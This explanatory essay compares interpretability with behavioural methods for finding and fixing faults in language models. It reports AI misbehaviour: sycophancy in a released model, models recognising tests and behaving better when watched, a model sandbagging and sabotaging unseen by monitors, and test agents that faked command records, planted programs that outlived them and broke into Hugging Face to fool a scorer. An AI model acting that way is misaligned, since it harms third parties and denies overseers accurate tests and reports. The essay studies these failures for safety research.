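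Hase and colleagues traced and edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They expected edits to work best in the layers where they had located the fact by tracing. At layer 6, the layer that the ROME editing method normally changes in this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts located there. At most other layers, there was almost no relationship between the tracing results and the success of the edits. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

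Those two figures exaggerate the failure a little. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tested other editing methods, and erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation in editing success on average, and adding tracing results still raised the share explained by at most 3.2 percentage points.

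One possible reason is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so another layer can outweigh the one that stores the fact. If an edit makes layer 6 add 5 to the score for "Portland" while layer 15 still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", the model answers "Portland". Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. They find this puzzling too, because later layers usually depend on getting the right information from earlier ones.

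Causal tracing helped researchers by directing them to the MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets others. So a rough idea of the mechanism helped with editing, but a detailed map for each fact did not. Such a map could still interest someone who wants to know how models recall facts. But researchers often test these maps by editing the location they identify and checking whether the output changes, which is weak evidence that a map is right if editing elsewhere would have worked as well.

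### Steering against prompting

Steering is supposed to let people control a model through concepts they have found inside it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with asking the model directly. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer.

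Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is 0 if any score is 0. An answer that scored 2, 2 and 1 would get $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5$.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text. On this second scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

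| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | 0.615–0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting performed best, and its lead over the steering methods was larger on the larger model. LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method, also works on internals, since it trains small changes to the model's activations, but using it doesn't require anyone to interpret those changes.

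Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and the worst for steering the model. Similarly, a thermometer measures a room's temperature, but heating it won't warm the room. When Wu and colleagues chose sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, detection improved to 0.917 but steering got slightly worse. As with facts in GPT-J, finding information in the model was a poor guide to changing what the model does with it.

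The task suited prompting, because a cooperative model will usually mention a bridge if asked. Prompting is less dependable when a user tries to get around the developer's instructions. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the original instruction.

Bad labels explain part of the sparse autoencoders' poor score. An automated system had written the labels, and they often described single words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label the features, and steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. That is a large improvement, though LoRA was the weakest of the three fine-tuning methods in AxBench and scored well below prompting. Needing labelled examples also removes one of the main advantages of sparse autoencoders, their ability to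 find concepts without them.

### Shaping what fine-tuning teaches

Training a model on one thing can also teach it something else, and prompting can't easily fix this. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A developer would like the model to learn the narrow task without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

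One approach uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes how to calculate one from five pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. Researchers average the activations over the model's replies to each prompt, take the difference for each pair, and average the five differences.

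In preventative steering, developers add this vector $v$ to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

and remove it before anyone uses the model. It seems odd to prevent sycophancy by adding it. But suppose the training examples call for 3 units of sycophancy and the model starts with none. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply all 3. If the vector already supplies 2, the weights only need to supply 1, and that is all that remains when the developers take the vector away.

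Chen and Arditi recommend the method because it preserves general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues independently tested it on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up claims). Without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% on the trait they had been taught. The table gives their scores with the strongest steering, and how often they complied with harmful requests in a test called HarmBench.

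| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful compliance without and with hallucination steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits. It had little effect on general ability, since scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the researchers increased the steering. But the hallucination vector affected the models' refusals far more than it affected hallucination. Much of this effect may have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data seems to have weakened.

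The side effect was mostly welcome, but someone who knew only the vector's label would not have expected it. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. On the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test and fell from 67% to 61% on another. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues also introduced in 2025, removes a concept during training instead of adding it. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations, using sparse autoencoders or a standard statistical method, and pick out those that seem to represent something unwanted. If $v$ is such a direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations at every training step with

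$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, for example, this leaves $(0, 4)$. The model has to learn the task without using that direction. Casademunt and colleagues reported about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task. They didn't need to change the training data or collect examples of the misaligned answers. This is one of the better arguments for understanding a model's internals, because someone has to interpret the directions to decide which to remove.

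*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a control. Removing a group of persona directions throughout fine-tuning eliminated misaligned answers in all 83 groups of test questions. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%, almost the same as with no removal, so the choice of directions mattered. However, the random directions may have carried less of the model's activity, in which case removing them disturbed the model less.

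Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised the growth of certain features instead of removing them. They first trained a model that became misaligned and compared its sparse autoencoder features with the original model's. They kept features that could produce misalignment when they steered the original model and reduce it when they steered the misaligned one. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that grows with misalignment, the penalty is

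$$\max(0,\; z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{original}})^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation. If the activation rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9, and if it falls there is no penalty.

Their test was demanding because the model had to learn a narrow task, giving bad advice on a subject such as money, without becoming harmful in general. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14%. The researchers selected features for their effects, so the method would work even if nobody knew what the features meant.

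With much longer training, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. More generally, training a model against an internal measure can make the measure unreliable, because the model may learn to produce the same behaviour in a way the measure doesn't detect.

Some methods limit these problems without using internals. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. This resembles preventative steering, but uses words instead of a vector. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting made models harder to attack with no visible loss of ability, and reduced but did not eliminate unwanted changes in their personas. Such changes were prevented more effectively by penalising a model for moving its output probabilities too far from the original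 model's, but training became harder to tune or the model lost some ability.

Developers can also just stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In another experiment, with medical data, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

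Ustaomeroglu and Qu say their penalty gives a better balance of safety and usefulness than inoculation prompting, preventative steering or a penalty on output changes. If independent researchers confirm this, it will be good evidence that using internals can improve fine-tuning. But a developer would sensibly try stopping training early first, since this takes no extra work and doesn't require training a misaligned model to study.

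### Training against disturbed activations

In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This doesn't help with a trigger they can't find. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead. Write $h(x)$ for the activations at some layer, $g$ for the rest of the network and $L$ for the error compared with the desired output $y$. Training then looks for weights that make the worst case as mild as possible:

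$$\min_{\text{weights}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(h(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

At each step, an algorithm finds a disturbance $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the output as bad as it can. Training then adjusts the weights so that the disturbance worsens the output less.

The system that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 shows why this might work. Suppose one unit has a value $t$ that is 1 when the factors appear and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs the right answer plus $wt$, where $w$ is a weight that causes the harm. With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(wt)^2$, the gradient for $w$ is $wt^2$. On every input the developers can produce, $t$ is 0, so the gradient is 0 and ordinary training never changes $w$.

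If a disturbance pushes $t$ to 1, the gradient is $w$. With a step size of 0.1, each training step multiplies $w$ by 0.9, leaving about 0.5% of it after 50 steps. The developers have almost removed the harmful response without finding the factors or learning that the system was looking for them.

Stephen Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on image classifiers and language models in *Defending against unforeseen failure modes with latent adversarial training* (2024). Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved both resistance to new kinds of attack and performance on normal data. Wu and colleagues list it among the methods that make language models more robust.

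It gives no guarantee, though. If the harmful response in the example began only when $t$ passed 0.9, and $\epsilon$ were 0.5, training would not remove that response. A larger $\epsilon$ would reach it, but might also train the model on activations that no real input could cause and so weaken its ordinary skills.

Latent adversarial training needs access to a model's internals, but an algorithm chooses how to disturb them, and nobody has to know what the disturbances represent. The method's success is therefore a reason to want access to a model's weights, but not evidence that understanding them improves behaviour.

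### Analysis that improved models

Potts, who also worked on AxBench, thinks it unfair to say that interpretability hasn't improved AI. His oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to show what the layers of an image classifier respond to. The pictures showed that the first layer of a leading classifier captured very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that the second layer contained distortions. Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters, placed closer together, and the classifier improved. This is a strong example because what they saw inside the network suggested a particular repair.

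He also mentions register tokens. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that some image transformers had unusually large activations at plain patches of background. The networks seemed to store information about the whole image there. The researchers added a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead. This removed the unusual activations and improved performance on some tasks. Here too, people probably wouldn't have thought of the change without looking inside the networks.

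Another of Potts's examples is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Maria Lopez" appears early in a text, an induction head can help the model predict "Lopez" after a later "Maria". Potts says this discovery led to better state space models, which carry forward a running summary instead of using every earlier token directly. The mechanism suggested to designers what these models lacked, but they could check for the missing skill by testing outputs.

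AxBench weakens his example of better steering, because even the best steering vectors did worse than prompting. He also defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal, intuitive analysis, such as the work that helped models handle longer texts, and few people would deny that engineers benefit from studying what they build. A list of successes also can't show how often similar research led nowhere, or whether trial and error would have found the same improvements.

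Potts is much less positive about interpretability's value for safety. He wrote in 2025 that safety gains had come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and building reliable software around models. He points to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic that year. People noticed the problem in its outputs, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when such testing starts to fail.

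### What automated researchers chose

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents choose between methods that use a model's internals and methods that don't. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each tried to correct one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. They could train the models on any data they were allowed to build and could alter activations, but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. About 24% of the 1,601 methods they proposed used steering.

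The winning method for sycophancy was one of them. It makes two copies of the model and steers one, the teacher, away from sycophancy. The other copy, which is not steered, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, so the improvement ends up in its weights.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search for sycophancy with some techniques forbidden. They measured the best method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score.

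| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus learning from a copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Learning from a copy made the biggest difference, and it involves no study of internals. In the last row, steering seems to have helped further, but those agents could also use several other techniques, and each row comes from a single search.

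For deception, the winning method trained a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. This closed 82% of the gap without steering. The agent did use one idea about mechanism when it trained only the attention layers. Earlier research suggested that MLP layers hold factual knowledge, and the agent was trying to preserve that knowledge. This may have helped, but the experiments on GPT-J are a reason to doubt that knowing where facts are stored shows which layers to train.

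A human researcher independently proposed almost the same fix for deception and supported it with evidence from internals. In an earlier experiment on the same small model, copying activations from a neutral prompt into a run with a pressuring prompt raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggests that the model still had the right answer available under pressure. The agent reached the same conclusion just from the model's correct answers when nobody pressures it.

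Other winning methods probably relied even less on internals. For power seeking, 95% of the proposed methods trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. For jailbreaks, however, the agents combined safety training with edits to a direction in the activations that controls refusal. In a separate test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, another agent could change only the training data. It raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

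For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on tests that the agents hadn't seen. However, they made the models worse at following detailed instructions in every case, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures. The check on general ability was too coarse to reject most drops of that size.

These successes depended on good tests of the unwanted behaviour. When a team of agents worked with only one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. Of two other tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues point out that if a rare or unknown failure has no test, the agents would have no score to improve. Methods such as latent adversarial training and concept ablation may be more useful there, because they don't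 require anyone to have seen an input that causes the failure.

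## What deployed systems show

In most of the experiments on finding and fixing flaws, researchers had planted the flaw or already knew how to provoke it. Companies that release AI systems also face faults that nobody intended. Some have published accounts of how they found these faults, and one let outsiders investigate after a serious incident.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

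Before the release, OpenAI ran the update through its standard tests, gave it to a small group of users and asked experienced staff to talk to it. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some of the staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company decided that the good results outweighed a few people's impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

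Staff spent the two days after the release watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night they changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks the cause was a change in how it rewarded the model during training. Several sources score each answer, and the company sets each source's weight. The update added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main measure and 3 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 7. The honest answer wins by 7.5 to 6.1 if users' clicks have a weight of 10%, but the flattering one wins by 6.4 to 6.0 if the weight is 40%.

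OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says other changes in the update may have contributed. Its account doesn't describe any experiment that isolates one change, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven. The repair didn't depend on the diagnosis, because going back to an earlier version works whatever the cause.

Potts counts this case against interpretability. He wrote that he would have been convinced the research was going to help with safety if advanced interpretability had played a meaningful role in dealing with it. He is right that nobody seems to have needed to examine GPT-4o's internals. But this is weak evidence that doing so couldn't have helped, since OpenAI wasn't checking releases for sycophancy by any method. A probe might have caught the problem, but so might a short test of whether the model agrees with bad ideas, which would have been easier to build.

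Potts also says that informal analysis found the cause. By his broad definition of interpretability, the case is therefore a small success for the field. It counts only against interpretability that examines weights and activations.

The fault also counts against the narrow form of the out-of-distribution argument, because it appeared in ordinary conversations, without a rare trigger or an unfamiliar input. The people in the trial saw it and liked it. It fits the other problem Filan described to AXRP, in which an answer looks good but isn't.

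### Models that recognise tests

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most when a model acts differently as a result, because its behaviour in tests can then be misleading.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the special case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure.

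Comparisons between models can mislead when the models recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5.9%. If the next version recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1%. The new version will look much safer, although both misbehave equally often in real use. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

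Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when it was reasoning at length. This doesn't mean the model behaved better in those samples.

Testers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, mentioned being tested less often than the model before it. But Anthropic warned in its system card that further internal and external analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The commentator thezvi quotes this warning in *Claude Opus 4.6* and predicts that later models will get better at recognising tests while mentioning it less.

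Later models have not followed a simple trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of tests more often than its recent predecessors, but data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

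### Suppressing the awareness

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for evaluation awareness, and they can also weaken it to see whether the model behaves worse. One way is to calculate a direction that roughly represents "this is a test", using a method similar to the one for persona vectors, then steer the model away from it and repeat the same safety tests. If the model misbehaves more often, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test.

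Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that suppressed the model's thought of being tested, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, according to thezvi. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that the same suppression in Claude Opus 4.7 raised deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models.

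These experiments are some of the best evidence from released models that studying a model's internals can reveal something ordinary tests miss. The altered models misbehaved more often than the original models on the same prompts. With only the original rate of misbehaviour, researchers could not have known how far to trust it.

The higher rate isn't necessarily the rate in real use, though. Steering can damage a model in general, so researchers need to compare it with equally strong steering in a random direction. The direction for "this is a test" may also overlap with one for "something is wrong here", because many safety tests offer the model a suspicious opportunity, such as a password left in plain sight. Removing both could make a model careless about real temptations too. Conversely, if some of the model's awareness of being tested lies outside the direction that researchers found,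 the measured rate will be too low.

Anthropic also uses a model's internals to choose which transcripts its staff should read. For Claude Opus 4.7, the company picked sparse autoencoder features related to concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It kept the training transcripts in which these features were most active, with a cut-off at the 99th percentile, then grouped and read them. A filter like this would keep 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts even if the model had done nothing wrong, so being selected is weak evidence of misbehavior until somebody reads the transcript.

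Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The tests alone revealed this behavior, but analysis of the model's internals also indicated that it was aware, while it acted, that it was doing something it shouldn't.

The reason a model misbehaves can affect how developers fix it. If a model deletes a user's files because it has misread a request, its developers might make it better at understanding requests. If it knows that it shouldn't delete them and does so anyway, better understanding won't help much. Finding out which happened is still about behaviour, since it helps developers predict what the model will do next and how to prevent it.

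### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of whether it stays within its instructions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra also received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Models probably find tasks based on real work harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, so such simulations are a reasonable way to deal with evaluation awareness without looking inside the model.

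Astra's chain of thought is less useful to people who monitor it. OpenAI found that the model can control what it writes there better than Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and they also missed some of its acts of sabotage. OpenAI called the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

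OpenAI points out that these failures came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, it concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

This is a good argument for white-box methods, but it doesn't show that they work. The overview's evidence comes from tests, monitoring and written reasoning, and the overview gives no example of activations revealing something that the chain of thought concealed. Monitoring only a model's actions may be enough for some purposes. Forkast reports that this kind of monitoring worked better on Astra than on Sol.

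One dispute about Astra is whether recurrent depth contributed to its loss of monitorability. In this technique, activations pass through the same layers several times, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. OpenAI says the technique has little or nothing to do with the loss. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* doubts that, and also doubts that all of Astra's better behaviour is good news. The two doubts are related because a good test score is weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere if the model reveals less of its reasoning and often recognises tests.

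In September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators soon knew what the agents had done, and then tried to find out why. OpenAI gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

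*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a system for downloading software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

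Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out the formula that generated the flags, so they could produce the answers to any task and had no need to steal them. They didn't submit those answers because they thought a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified weakness. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool this scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

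Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
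| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% acted mainly to find solutions or records of other attempts.

All of this comes from text, mainly about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also interviewed OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and they used no probes or sparse autoencoders. By the definitions used so far, this was a black-box investigation of motives.

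A chain of thought may not match the computation behind it, but there are reasons to take these fairly seriously. One is that they fit the agents' actions. Some agents planted small programs that would run after the agents had shut down and report how the scorer worked, which makes little sense for an agent that is only trying to get an answer. The agents also showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, although they worked hard to disguise their actions. One agent's chain of thought even included the question of whether anyone was logging it.

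The classification of motives is less reliable because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for it and had no time to check it carefully. Sol often accepted an agent's own view of events. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### What the motive was good for

Knowing the agents' motive was useful for predicting their behavior. An agent that wants answers should stop when it has them, but these agents didn't. Protecting the answers better wouldn't have removed their reason to attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

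It also changed the meaning of one of the most alarming discoveries. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Almost all the reasoning that the investigators found was about fooling the automatic scorer or getting past security checks, with only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people. The faked records would look the same if the agents were hiding from their overseers, but agents that plan to do that are likely to be much harder to control later.

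Some of the interest in the agents' motives had little to do with predicting what they would do. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer helps people design better tests, but it also affects how much blame belongs to the people who set up this one. Hugging Face could reasonably expect to be told the answer even if OpenAI had shut down every model involved.

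People also cared about what the agents deserved. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for its name so that people could honour it. Nobody would want to honour an agent that stayed out only because it ran out of time, although it too would have taken no part in the attack. The request makes most sense if good reasons deserve credit in themselves, though the commenter may have been partly joking, and also wanted to set a precedent that might encourage later models to behave well.

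That depends on whether an AI agent can deserve anything. If it can't, "malicious" and "virtuous" are at most useful labels for what it will tend to do.

The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they accepted instructions from the message board so readily. METR wants future investigations to cover more, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

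### Who reports, and what they leave out

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. They decide which tests to run and which results to publish, and they benefit from looking careful. They can be critical of themselves, as OpenAI was about GPT-4o, but readers usually can't check their claims about a model's internals without its weights.

Outside investigators are more independent, but not completely. OpenAI set the period that the Hugging Face investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. For commercial reasons, it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's model.

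Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

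Another difficulty is that AI evaluators may judge a model favorably just because they share its assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that most of the evaluators in that system card came from the same family of models as Opus 4.8. The critique claims that Anthropic states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

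These cases are also a poor sample, because we hear about faults that became public or that a company chose to discuss, and rarely about probes that raised false alarms or found nothing. In the auditing exercises with planted flaws, researchers could compare an investigator who had white-box tools with one who had only a chat window. Nobody made that comparison for GPT-4o or the Hugging Face agents, so we don't know whether a probe would have caught the sycophancy before release, or whether activations would have revealed a motive that the agents never wrote down.

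### Whether evidence from internals can persuade anyone

A developer who finds something alarming inside a model may have to persuade others to take an expensive step, such as withdrawing the model. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Greenblatt argues that evidence from the model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade them.

Greenblatt imagines a method that gets a model to predict an action's consequences honestly. The method indicates that an action the model has proposed would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. But people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt doubts that they would take drastic steps, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. He also doubts that they would do so because a deception probe went off at a suspicious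 moment. He thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not be enough.

This is a claim about persuasion, since a probe could be right and still convince nobody. Greenblatt also sees several uses for a model's internals. They could help researchers find an input on which the model plainly misbehaves, or support one explanation of a bad action over another. Staff who trust a detector could take extra precautions, or use it to test ways of preventing misalignment. A company could also promise to act if a particular detector goes off.

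The GPT-4o case mostly supports him. OpenAI acted within days once the bad answers were public. The warnings before the release had also come from the model's behaviour, because staff who talked to it felt uneasy. But OpenAI overruled them because the measurements looked good. A high reading from a well-tested sycophancy probe might have counted for more than their unease because it was a number.

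Anthropic's suppression experiments have roughly the form that Greenblatt recommends. Researchers alter the activations and report deceptive behaviour, which non-experts can understand. A sceptic could still argue that tampering with the model caused the deception. Greenblatt raises a similar worry about searching too hard for inputs that produce bad behaviour, because enough effort might make any model look misaligned. Anthropic released the models, but it considered the overall risk very low, so the release doesn't show that the company found the evidence unpersuasive.

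With Claude Mythos 5, the behaviour came first, and evidence from the model's internals then helped to interpret it. Greenblatt expects internals to have this modest role. The Hugging Face attack was alarming even without such evidence, and OpenAI says it introduced strict controls on training and evaluations afterwards.

None of these cases tests the central claim, which is about a model that has behaved well but has alarming internals. There is some reason to be less pessimistic than Greenblatt. Juries accept DNA evidence, although few jurors could explain the chemistry, because the method has a long record of being right. People might come to trust a deception probe for the same reason, but only after many cases in which it flagged deception and they later confirmed it in some other way, probably by catching the model in the act. That trust would still rest on behaviour, but on the behaviour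 of the models in those earlier cases.

Greenblatt's argument creates a harder problem for people who care about mechanism even when outputs are the same. Two hiring programs might reject the same applicants for different reasons, or two systems might give the same answers while only one of them suffers. People who believe such differences matter may be right, but they can't point to any difference in behaviour. They would have to convince others with evidence about internal mechanisms, which Greenblatt expects people to ignore.
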